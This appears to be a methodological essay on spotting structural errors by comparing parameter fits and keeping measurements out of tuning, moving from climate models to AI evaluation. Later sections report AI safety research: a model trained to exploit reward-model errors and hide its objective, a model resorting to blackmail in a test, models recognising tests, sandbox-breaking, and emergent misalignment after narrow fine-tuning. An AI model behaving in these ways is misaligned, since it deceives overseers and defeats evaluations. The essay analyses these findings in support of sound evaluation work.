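In 2007, Golaz, Larson and colleagues published a way to find structural errors in a model by tuning it, which Larson, Golaz and colleagues describe more briefly in *Diagnosing Structural Errors in Climate Model Parameterizations*. The method is to fit the parameters to one dataset, fit them again to another, and look for parameters whose best values differ. A correct model's true parameter values would suit both datasets, so if no single value of a parameter suits both, the model must have a structural error somewhere.

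In the notation used earlier, let dataset 1 have sensitivities $A_1$ and $B_1$, and dataset 2 have $A_2$ and $B_2$. The same fault $\delta$ then shifts the fitted parameters by different amounts, and the difference is

$$\Delta a_1 - \Delta a_2 = (A_2^{+}B_2 - A_1^{+}B_1)\,\delta$$

The scoring model that left out clarity is a simple example. Its slope was 2.8 when fitted to the evaluation questions and would be 1.2 if refitted to the harder subjects. Each fit matches its own data perfectly, but the error is visible in the difference of 1.6 between the slopes.

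Larson and colleagues tested a model of the clouds in a single column of air. They used two datasets from detailed simulations of very different clouds, scattered cumulus near Barbados and a flat layer of stratocumulus over the ocean. They fitted ten parameters to the amount of cloud and the water in it. Many different combinations of values fitted about equally well, so they ran the optimiser 400 times for each dataset from different starting points. This gave them a range of good values for each parameter and let them check whether the ranges for the two datasets overlapped.

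For two parameters, called $C_7$ and $C_{11}$, they barely did. $C_7$ affects how strongly air pressure damps the upward transport of heat and moisture, and $C_{11}$ affects the asymmetry between rising and sinking air. That was a useful clue, because cumulus clouds have narrow, strong updraughts and broad, weak downdraughts, while in stratocumulus the two are about equal. The researchers replaced each constant with a function of this asymmetry, or skewness, $S$:

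$$C_7(S) = C_{7b} + (C_{7a} - C_{7b})\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}(S/C_{7c})^2}$$

$C_7$ is now close to $C_{7a}$ in stratocumulus and moves towards $C_{7b}$ in cumulus. With the same change to $C_{11}$, one set of parameters gave reasonable results for both kinds of cloud.

The new model has 14 parameters instead of ten, so it was likely to fit two datasets better anyway. Stronger evidence comes from four other cloud cases that the researchers had not used in the fit. In one of them, most versions of the old model had underestimated the water near the cloud top by nearly 50%, and the new model was almost exactly right. Results for the other three changed only modestly.

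The test shows that an error exists, but people have to work out how to fix it. Larson and colleagues call their two functions purely empirical and say that compensating errors have undoubtedly influenced the new values too. In *CLUBB-SILHS*, a manual for the same cloud model, Larson (2019) recommends setting $C_{7a}$ and $C_{7b}$ equal, which makes $C_7$ a constant again. Letting $C_7$ vary may therefore have been a less important part of the repair than it first seemed.

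The conclusion also depends on the accuracy of the data. Larson and colleagues treated the detailed simulations as perfect, but an error in one of them could also have made the two fits differ.

### Dropping the targets that conflict

*A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a whole climate model with 34 parameters. Its targets are satellite-based measurements of sunlight, heat, water vapour and rain, averaged over bands of latitude. The researchers ran the model with 100 different settings and then did the following:

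1. For each target, they found the two parameters that affected it most and trained an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the climate model, on those two.
2. They drew a million candidate settings and kept those for which the observed value was within two standard deviations of the emulator's prediction. They dropped a target if too few candidates could match it, with a minimum of 10% in the first round.
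3. They compared targets that depend on the same two parameters. If almost no candidate matched both targets in a pair, the pair was in conflict. They dropped the target with the most conflicts and repeated the check.
4. They combined the remaining limits on all the parameters. If no candidate survived, they tried again with many more, typically 100 times as many, before concluding that the model couldn't match the targets together.

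Step 3 applies the two-fit test to pairs of targets. The larger sample in step 4 guards against a false alarm, because the acceptable region can be tiny even when the model is correct. If the data limit each of five parameters to 5% of its range, a million random candidates will contain fewer than one acceptable setting on average.

The first round cut the plausible region to about 0.3% of its original size. After the second round, the best setting's typical error was 2% to 16% smaller than the model's default on all six target quantities.

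Many modellers instead deal with structural error by widening the tolerances, so that a setting can miss a target by more and still count as acceptable. The discrepancy terms described earlier make a similar allowance. The researchers repeated the second round with the tolerance raised from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations and a less strict criterion for keeping a target. Fewer targets now limited the parameters. Worse, the fit again included a Southern Ocean rainfall target that the method had previously dropped. That target alone confined one parameter, the size at which cloud ice turns to snow, to a narrow and wrong range. As a result, the simulated effect of clouds on outgoing heat at northern mid-latitudes was more tightly clustered than before and further from the observations.

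The researchers changed two settings at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tolerance. They also caution that methods that weight their targets may behave differently. Still, the wider tolerance didn't make the result more cautious, though one might expect it to.

Sometimes no setting is acceptable. Salter, Williamson and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty quantification for computer models with spatial output using calibration-optimal bases*, call this the terminal case and say that modellers must rethink either the model or the tolerance. Standard Bayesian calibration can hide the problem because it always produces a most likely value. In an example by Salter and colleagues, the model's output at that value was about 30 standard deviations away from the observations.

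Dropping targets has its own risks. None of the original 100 runs matched both the planet's total outgoing heat and the share of it that clouds trap. When the researchers left out the second target, the match to the first improved, but the matches to the second and to rainfall got worse, so somebody has to decide which matters more. The method also misses conflicts smaller than the emulator's uncertainty. Near Antarctica, one target required a higher value of a parameter and another a lower one, but the ranges they allowed overlapped slightly, so the method kept both targets and reported a very narrow range. The researchers also assumed that the observations had no error, so a fault in the satellite data would look like a fault in the model.

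### An invented example with two temperatures

The same test works for an AI system. Suppose a company's assistant answers short factual questions from memory, and questions about company documents with the help of a search component. The developers fit a confidence temperature to each kind of question separately. They get 1.30 for the factual questions, with a standard error of 0.05, and 1.62 for the document questions, with a standard error of 0.08. The difference, in standard errors, is

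$$\frac{1.62 - 1.30}{\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.08^2}} = \frac{0.32}{0.094} \approx 3.4$$

If the true temperatures were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 1,400 comparisons. Fitting a single temperature to all the questions would give about 1.39 and hide the difference.

The difference may be small in practice. For a yes-or-no answer with a raw confidence of 90%, the two separate temperatures give 84% and 80%, and the shared temperature gives 83%. The developers could use separate temperatures, as the published per-domain corrections do, and that may be all the users need. But the document questions clearly make the system more overconfident, and the developers don't yet know why.

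To find the component that behaves differently, the developers can give the model the correct passage for every document question and fit the temperature again. If it falls to about 1.3, the search is the likely cause, perhaps because the model stays confident when the search returns the wrong passage. If it stays near 1.6, they should look at how the model handles documents, for instance by fitting the temperature separately for short and long ones. They should also check the reference answers for the document questions, since wrong ones would raise that temperature too. After a repair, they should refit both temperatures and check whether the two agree.

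If the system has several fitted parameters, comparing them one at a time can mislead. In a sloppy fit, each parameter's two ranges may overlap even though no combination of values suits both datasets. It is better to compare all the parameters together:

$$Q = (\hat a_1 - \hat a_2)^{\top}(V_1 + V_2)^{-1}(\hat a_1 - \hat a_2)$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ contain the variances and covariances of the two sets of estimates. If the true values are the same and the two datasets are independent, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are parameters. With two parameters, a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level.

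### False alarms and shared errors

Comparing two fits requires accurate standard errors. If they are too small, as in the scaling-law fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, compatible fits can seem to conflict.

Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. Ten kinds of question make 45 pairs, so at the 5% level the developers should expect two or three significant differences even if every true temperature is the same. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, a difference must exceed about 3.26 standard errors to be significant, and the one in the example still does. With three parameters for each kind of question, there would be 135 comparisons and the threshold would rise to about 3.56 standard errors, so the difference in the example would no longer be significant. Developers who notice a difference only after looking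 through many pairs should test it again on new questions.

With a small dataset, the test can instead miss real differences. Given the standard errors in the example, it would miss a true difference of 0.18 about half the time. Agreement between two fits is therefore weak evidence unless both estimates are precise.

If an error affects both datasets in the same way, the two fits will agree however large the error is, and more data won't reveal it. For example, the model whose confidences were all 0.10 too high would need the same threshold on every kind of question. Similarly, a climate model that ignores light passing through the sides of clouds would probably need too much cloud in any two cumulus cases. For this reason, Larson and colleagues chose datasets from opposite ends of the range of low clouds. AI developers should likewise compare tasks that use the components differently, since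 fits to two random halves of one test set will almost always agree.

A shared error may still be visible if the parameter has a measurable real value. Hourdin and colleagues describe a climate model, GFDL CM3, that simulated too little warming over the twentieth century. Letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size could make the warming more realistic, but only at sizes smaller than observations support. Hourdin and colleagues regard a value outside its acceptable range as a sign of structural error, just like two best values that differ. Developers can check a judge's assumed error rates in the same way, but not a temperature, which is only a setting.

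## Measurements kept out of the fit

To find an error that affects both datasets in the same way, developers need a measurement that played no part in either fit. Test data can be "held out" in several senses, and the most common kind of held-out data can't reveal a compensating error, although many developers believe that keeping some test data held out gives them the measurement they need.

### Three meanings of "held out"

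Most often, held-out data means new cases of the same kind, scored on the same metric. These reveal overfitting.

The phrase can also mean shifted cases, which are scored with the same metric but come from a different distribution, such as another subject, language or group of users. A *held-out quantity* is a different property of the system, which developers measure only after the fit and never use to guide it. For example, if they tuned a threshold to get the right share of correct answers, they could check afterwards whether the confidences that users see are accurate.

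The formula for unmeasured errors explains why this matters. After the fit, a quantity with sensitivities $C$ and $D$ is wrong by $(D - CA^{+}B)\,\delta$. For the old score on new cases of the same kind, $C = A$ and $D = B$, so the error is

$$(B - AA^{+}B)\,\delta = (I - AA^{+})B\,\delta$$

New cases from the same distribution as the fitted ones have the same residual, apart from sampling error. If the fit reduced that residual to zero, testing more of these cases will not expose the fault, because the fault and its offset recur together in every new sample. Only a measurement that responds differently from the fitted scores to the fault and its offset can expose the compensation. Scores on cases from a different distribution may respond differently, and so may a quantity kept out of the fit.

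Three of the earlier examples show the difference:

| Compensation | New cases of the same kind | Shifted cases | Held-out quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidences 0.10 too high, cut-off raised by 0.10 | Target met | Decisions still right if confidences are 0.10 too high there too | Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10 |
| One temperature for easy and hard questions | Calibration error of zero | 12 points overconfident if 90% of questions are hard | 15 points overconfident on hard questions alone |
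| Payment model that corrects the scanner | All payments correct | Pays a new supplier 100 times too much | Scanner reads only 80% of totals correctly |

In the first row, shifted cases don't reveal the fault because the errors compensate for each other everywhere. Similarly, in the heating experiments of Weston and colleagues, predictions for stronger and longer heating could be good even when the fitted material properties were wrong. A low score on shifted cases doesn't establish a fault either, because the new cases may be harder. Measuring a quantity kept out of the fit can be a more direct test, but someone has to think of a suitable quantity.

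### Overtuning, which new cases can reveal

Ordinary held-out cases are still worth having, because tuning does overfit. Schneider and colleagues, who call this overtuning, define it as follows. Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the setting with the best validation score after $t$ trials, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be the error of a setting on new data. The overtuning at that point is

$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$$

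Overtuning is how much higher the current setting's test error is than the lowest test error among the settings the search had previously selected. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement in test error over the first setting. A value of 0.1 means the search has lost a tenth of that improvement, and a value above 1 means the final setting is worse than the first.

Suppose a search starts with a test error of 0.30, reaches 0.20 and ends at 0.22. Its overtuning is 0.02, and its relative overtuning is 0.2. But a search that tries only one setting has no overtuning, even if its error is 0.35. Overtuning therefore measures how much progress a search lost, and doesn't show which of two searches produced the better model. A blog post by theodorju (2025) retells a similar example from the paper.

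Schneider and colleagues computed relative overtuning for past tuning runs from seven large studies. About 60% of runs had none, 70% had less than 0.1, and 10% had more than 1. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable when the improvement is that small. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others it occurred in more than half of the runs.

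In one of the studies, which included 14,400 runs, increasing the data from 500 to 5,000 observations roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Repeated cross-validation, which validates on different parts of the data in turn, lowered the odds by about 38% compared with a single validation set. The choice of learning algorithm mattered more. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model.

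Setting aside yet more data for the final choice can lead to worse models. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier work in which a separate selection set had this effect because it left less data for tuning.

### Models with equal scores that fail differently

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, is the standard reference on what ordinary held-out cases miss. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new cases of the same kind as the training data. Such models may behave very differently on other kinds of cases. To test this, they trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. They then compared the copies on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out.

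One experiment used 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, their average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on damaged ones. For every type of damage, the 95% interval for the correlation between the two accuracies included zero.

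Another experiment used BERT, an early language model. The researchers trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. The 100 resulting models ranged in accuracy only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which one of the people is described by a profession, and measured how closely the models' choices followed the real share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as earlier work had found between quite different types of models. It had almost no relation to accuracy, so developers could have chosen a less stereotyped model without losing accuracy, but they couldn't have identified it from the ordinary test.

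D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which identically trained models all share the same defect. A fault in a frozen component is usually structural because every refit contains it. The refitted models may therefore all do equally badly on a stress test. Developers who look only for disagreement between the models would miss the fault, so they should check the average result as well as the spread.

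### Later evidence on shifted cases

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that ordinary accuracy strongly predicts accuracy on shifted cases, across many models and kinds of shift. This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' results, because Miller, Taori and colleagues compared a wide range of models, whereas the copies in D'Amour's experiments had nearly identical accuracy. Better models can do better on shifted cases in general even if tiny differences in ordinary accuracy predict nothing. Tuning to a target resembles D'Amour's experiments, because the candidate settings that remain all have about the same score.

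The relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy has exceptions too. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially damaged images and for a set of tissue images. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy, on the same tissue images and on four of five other datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes how wrong labels can cause this. In an experiment with coloured digits, where colour was a misleading clue to the answer, the relation reversed when some training labels were wrong, but not if training stopped before the model had fitted those labels.

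A more recent experiment is closer to the tuning of AI products because it kept most of the system frozen. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition system with six different seeds, using 460 hours of clean speech as training data. They froze the speech encoder and the language model, and trained only a set of adapters and the module that connects the encoder to the language model. The trained parts still have about 53 million parameters, far more than the single parameter of a temperature or threshold.

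On held-out recordings of the same kind, the six runs had error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a different collection of recordings, their error rates spanned 8.57 points, and the run that had done best on the first set did worst. A larger model trained with three seeds showed the same pattern, though its error rates on the other recordings spanned only 2.66 points.

The seed also affected some groups of speakers more than others. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rate, the results of the six runs varied by 4.68 points. The usual confidence interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for the randomness of training. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed affected the gaps between groups considerably less, but it still had some effect.

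Larger models may vary less between training seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that large language models trained with different seeds become more alike again late in training, while small ones do not. The study compared the models' next-token probabilities, so the models might still differ on stress tests.

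### Choosing a quantity to hold out

A good held-out quantity responds to the suspect component differently than the fitted scores do. In the formula, $D$ should be far from $CA^{+}B$, and the resulting error should be large compared with the sampling error.

The best measurement to keep out of the fit isn't always obvious. In the law and medicine example, the fit left history answers 0.05 too high and chemistry answers 0.15 too low. With 100 questions per subject, the history error is only about one standard error, but the chemistry error is more than three. Chemistry is the better test even though the original fault doesn't affect it, because nothing in chemistry offsets the fitted constant. A subject with three-quarters of the inflation in law would show no error, however many questions the developers asked.

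It also helps to measure a quantity that the fitted parameter can't change. For example, adding a constant to every confidence leaves their order the same, so it doesn't change how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the fault makes that separation worse, fitting the constant can't compensate for it.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology with two fitted parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $d$ a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/d$, so early case counts determine only this combination. Both $\beta = 0.6$ with $d = 2$ and $\beta = 0.2$ with $d = 10$ give growth of 0.1 per day. But in the standard model, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and 15% with the second. More case counts from the same weeks wouldn't distinguish the two pairs,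 but a study of how long patients stay infectious easily would. D'Amour and colleagues note that real epidemic models use outside data of this kind.

Developers of AI systems can look for similar measurements. In the health guidance search, keyword matching made up for a weak encoder. The developers could reword some questions to share no keywords with the right passage. Keyword search would then help little, and the success rate would depend mostly on the encoder. Component substitution also provides held-out measurements, if nobody tuned the system on its results.

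Some of these measurements need no new data. If developers fitted a parameter to an average, they can break down the same answers by subject or type of user. They can also edit the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, as Chowdhury and D'Souza did with images.

### Training on 47 errors and testing on five

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) has a useful design for such measurements. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which is meant to score answers as people would. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model on documents that presented all 52 errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They kept the other five for measurement, and also introduced new errors during the test.

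The model exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. The only thing linking the 52 behaviours was the information that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores. Testing only the 47 trained behaviours couldn't have shown this, because a model that had learned 47 separate habits would have done equally well.

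The same split could test a repair. Suppose developers train a model to stop exploiting the 47 errors. If it still exploits the other five, the training has removed only the behavior it targeted and left the objective in place. If it stops exploiting those too, the training has probably changed the objective, though five errors are a small sample. A repair that missed a fifth of all such errors would still pass on all five about 33% of the time, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$.

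The five errors were held out of only one stage of training, because documents in the earlier stage had described them. The errors introduced during the test were entirely new to the model. Developers who report a held-out result should therefore state which stages of training excluded the test items.

In a further part of the experiment, training made one measurement unreliable but left another usable. At first, the model's answers to direct questions readily revealed its objective, which was to get high scores. The researchers then trained it never to reveal this, so those answers were no longer good evidence. But the training covered only the assistant's side of a conversation. When the researchers had the model write both sides, the lines it wrote for the user sometimes pointed to the hidden objective.

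Anthropic also asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them how it had been trained. Three found the objective, mainly through the documents about reward models in the training data. The fourth team had no access to that data and failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and real training data may not explain a model's objective so clearly.

### How a test stops being held out

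A test stops being held out when developers use its results to decide what to change. Suppose a safety test catches 90% of models with a certain fault, always passes sound models, and half of all candidate models have the fault. If a candidate passes at the first attempt, the chance that it has the fault is about 9%. Now suppose the developers respond to each failure by changing the model and testing again, up to 20 times, but none of the changes removes the fault. If the results are independent, a faulty model will pass at some point with a probability of

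$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

A pass now leaves a 47% chance of a fault, barely lower than the 50% at the start. Someone who saw only the final pass could not know this.

Reusing a test does not always cause this much damage. Schneider and colleagues cite a large study of data science competitions on Kaggle that found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants can score many models on the same public test set. Choosing the best of several models by their test scores exploits only sampling error, which is small when the test set is large.

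Designing changes around a particular held-out result is more harmful, because that quantity becomes another target of the fit and its sensitivities move from $C$ and $D$ into $A$ and $B$. If the developers also free a parameter to meet the new target, they may again have as many parameters as metrics, and the fit can hide any small fault. A larger test set doesn't prevent this. Training against one measure can also degrade another that nobody trained on.

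Developers can reduce the problem by recording each time a result leads to a change, and by saving some measurements for the final version. If that version fails and they repair it, they need a fresh measurement to check the repair. An independent group could run the test and report only a pass or a fail. This gives the developers less information to tune to, but the calculation shows that they can still tune to it if they can take the test often.

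### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

In 2025, this problem led to a public argument about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4, an investigation of whether the model deceived people, hid its goals or otherwise acted against its developers' intentions. A critic pointed out that Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many versions during training and used the results to guide the training. If the company keeps training until a version passes, the released version is certain to pass, whether it is well aligned, has learned to behave well only in the tested situations, or has recognised the tests and behaved accordingly.

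The critic also objected that Apollo Research, an outside group, had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, but had not tested the released version. The critic wanted evaluations that Anthropic would run only on the final version, outside tests of that version, more realistic scenarios, and an explanation of what each test would have shown if the model had been misaligned.

Several people who had worked on the assessment replied that the case for release rested mainly on the model's limited ability to cause catastrophic harm, and that the assessment was not meant to prove the model safe. They said most of the work had been an active search for bad behaviour, which is harder to tune a model to than a fixed list of tests. They had also left some behaviours largely alone. For example, when the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, they chose not to train on similar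 scenarios because they didn't understand the cause and thought such a patch would be too narrow.

They also said that when one evaluation had strongly influenced training, they gave more weight to other evaluations. If the model had been hiding its aims, they would have expected at least one earlier version to reveal them by mistake.

The Anthropic researchers agreed that the tests needed more realistic scenarios and that they had not kept any evaluation aside until the end. One of them conceded that an active search only delays the problem, because developers can also keep changing a model until their best search finds nothing. The two sides still disagreed, mostly about how much Anthropic had tuned to its tests, which outsiders couldn't check.

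The decision not to train on the blackmail scenarios is the best part of the reply, because it kept them useful as a measurement. But the critic was right that a previously unused final test would have been stronger evidence than anything in the assessment.

### Evidence from the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report of a model's test results. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on iterative model evaluations, so repeated testing was still part of the process. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations mainly measure hacking ability, so the incidents amounted to an unplanned held-out measurement of alignment.

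The evaluator METR and other outside groups tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing such a version can give a cautious estimate of the released model's abilities. It gives weaker evidence about how the released model will behave, because later training may have changed its behavior, as with Apollo's test in 2025.

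Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. New test cases won't solve the problem if the model recognises those as tests too. Anthropic also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. These can reveal things that test scores miss, but each counts as held out only if its results haven't guided training.

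## Behaviour that the fitted scores do not measure

A list of the possible errors, like the 52 that Anthropic's researchers invented, makes it easier to choose a measurement to keep out of the fit. Developers of ordinary products don't have such a list. They tune a system to a few scores and leave much of its other behaviour unmeasured. In the earlier formula for unmeasured errors, $D\,\delta$ is an old fault that the fit left in place, and $C\,\Delta a$ is a new one that the fit introduced. Fine-tuning with very few trained weights is a good place to look for both, because it changes a handful of numbers and leaves billions frozen.

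### How low-rank adapters and TinyLoRA work

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192. At rank 1, $B$ reduces the input to a single number, and the adapter adds $A$ times that number to the output, so it can change the output along only one direction.

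A rank-1 adapter on every layer of a model with 8 billion parameters still has about 3 million numbers. Morris and colleagues got below this by building on an earlier method called LoRA-XS, which first breaks $W$ down into its strongest patterns, $W \approx U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are directions in the input, the columns of $U$ are directions in the output, and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each link between them. LoRA-XS trains only a small matrix $R$ that recombines these patterns. TinyLoRA, the new method, replaces $R$ with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices $P_i$:

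$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_i v_i P_i\right)V^{\top}$$

Training changes only the weights $v_i$, which several matrices can share. Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the experiments, has 196 matrices to adapt, so giving each matrix its own single weight requires 196 weights. Sharing reduces the total to 13, or even to one.

### What 13 trained parameters achieved

Morris and colleagues first trained the model on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate written solutions word by word. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer is correct.

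| Trained parameters | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training may need more parameters because a written solution contains many details that don't affect the answer, and the model has to learn those too.

A second experiment used reinforcement learning on harder problems and tested the model on six sets of mathematics questions. Training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion, which raised it to 55.2.

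The two experiments give different GSM8K baselines for the same model, 76% and 88.2%. Training 13 parameters raised the score only 3.6 points above the higher baseline, which Morris and colleagues took from earlier work. A different prompt or answer format may explain the gap between the baselines. If so, part of the 15-point gain in the first experiment could come from the model learning how to present its answers.

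Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of plain text. They can't contain a method for solving word problems, so most of the ability must already have been in the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example by writing longer solutions. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their original training. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters.

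Morris and colleagues tested the model only on mathematics. They didn't test whether it still refused dangerous requests, admitted uncertainty or answered medical questions as it had before. Fitting only a few parameters limits the number of ways a model can change, but not how far it can change in each. Training adjusted the 13 parameters for mathematics alone, but they also affect every other behaviour.

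### A guarantee for the measured reward

Small adapters do offer strong protection against overfitting. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this into a numerical guarantee. If an adapter takes up $b$ bits, there are at most about $2^b$ adapters of that size, so training has only a limited number of ways to fit accidents of the sample. For answers scored 0 or 1, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

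$$R \ge \hat R - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + 2\ln b + \ln(2/\eta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average reward on $m$ training prompts with $n$ answers to each, and $R$ is the expected reward on new prompts from the same distribution.

Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary rank-64 adapter for a model with 4 billion parameters, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter with 3,984 numbers to imitate it. They rounded each number to one of five values. The resulting mathematics adapter takes up 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. With 456,285 training problems and 64 answers to each, the formula subtracts about 8.6 points at 95% confidence. Another 2.2 points account for measuring the reward on a random sample of 4,096 of the problems. Accuracy on new problems of the same kind should therefore be at most about 11 points below the measured figure.

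For database queries, which had 2.5 million training examples, the formula subtracts a total of about 6 points. The rank-64 adapters take up nearly 15,000 times as many bits on average, so the formula would subtract far more than 100 points and guarantee nothing. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the small adapters' guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

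This is good evidence that the gains will carry over to new cases of the same kind. But $R$ and $\hat R$ are averages of the same reward, so if the checker accepts a correct final answer with invalid reasoning, that answer also counts as a success in the guarantee. The score in the formula need not be the one used in training, so developers could apply the theorem to another behaviour, such as valid reasoning. They would have to score that behaviour, and the result would cover only the same kind of prompts.

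For other kinds of prompts, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is an ordinary test on new questions with known answers, with an error margin. They tested each of the four adapters on the other three domains. The guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's accuracy in nine of the 12 combinations. The worst result was for the database adapter on mathematics, where the guaranteed accuracy was 4.0 points lower, but the margin accounts for about 2.4 of those points. The tests showed no sign of serious damage, but they covered only tasks with a right answer.

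### Emergent misalignment from small adapters

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data can make it misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied how this depends on adapter size. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, 100 times each. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but clearly at odds with human values.

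| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The smallest adapter caused the most misalignment. In a separate comparison, the misalignment rate was 3.4% with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3% after training all the weights on the same data. Smaller models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, did not show this effect, and their misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Training more weights does not reliably prevent misalignment, which also depended on the data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice.

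Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank adapter has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a "misalignment persona", a pattern in the model's internal activity that was already there and happens to help with the task. Training shifted the model's internal activity towards the persona at rank 1 (cosine 0.17) and away from it when they trained all the weights (cosine −0.10). When they added the persona's direction to a related model, 2.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. These results support the explanation, but they all come from one model family, and some from a single training run.

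Suppressing the persona can also increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from it during training on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%.

Developers who look only at how well the model fits the training data won't notice misalignment elsewhere in its behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a run that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. Misalignment also varied across questions, and the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning predicted the scores on individual questions.

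Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the change is abrupt. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment with risky financial advice and a 14-billion-parameter model, but found no internal change that reliably marked its start. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and more bad advice no longer had any effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again, so the apparent fix had depended on this superficial difference.

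StrongReject, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, also showed no strong signal of the misalignment. The misaligned model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but StrongReject contains only harmful requests. A developer who used it as the only safety check could easily have missed the fault.

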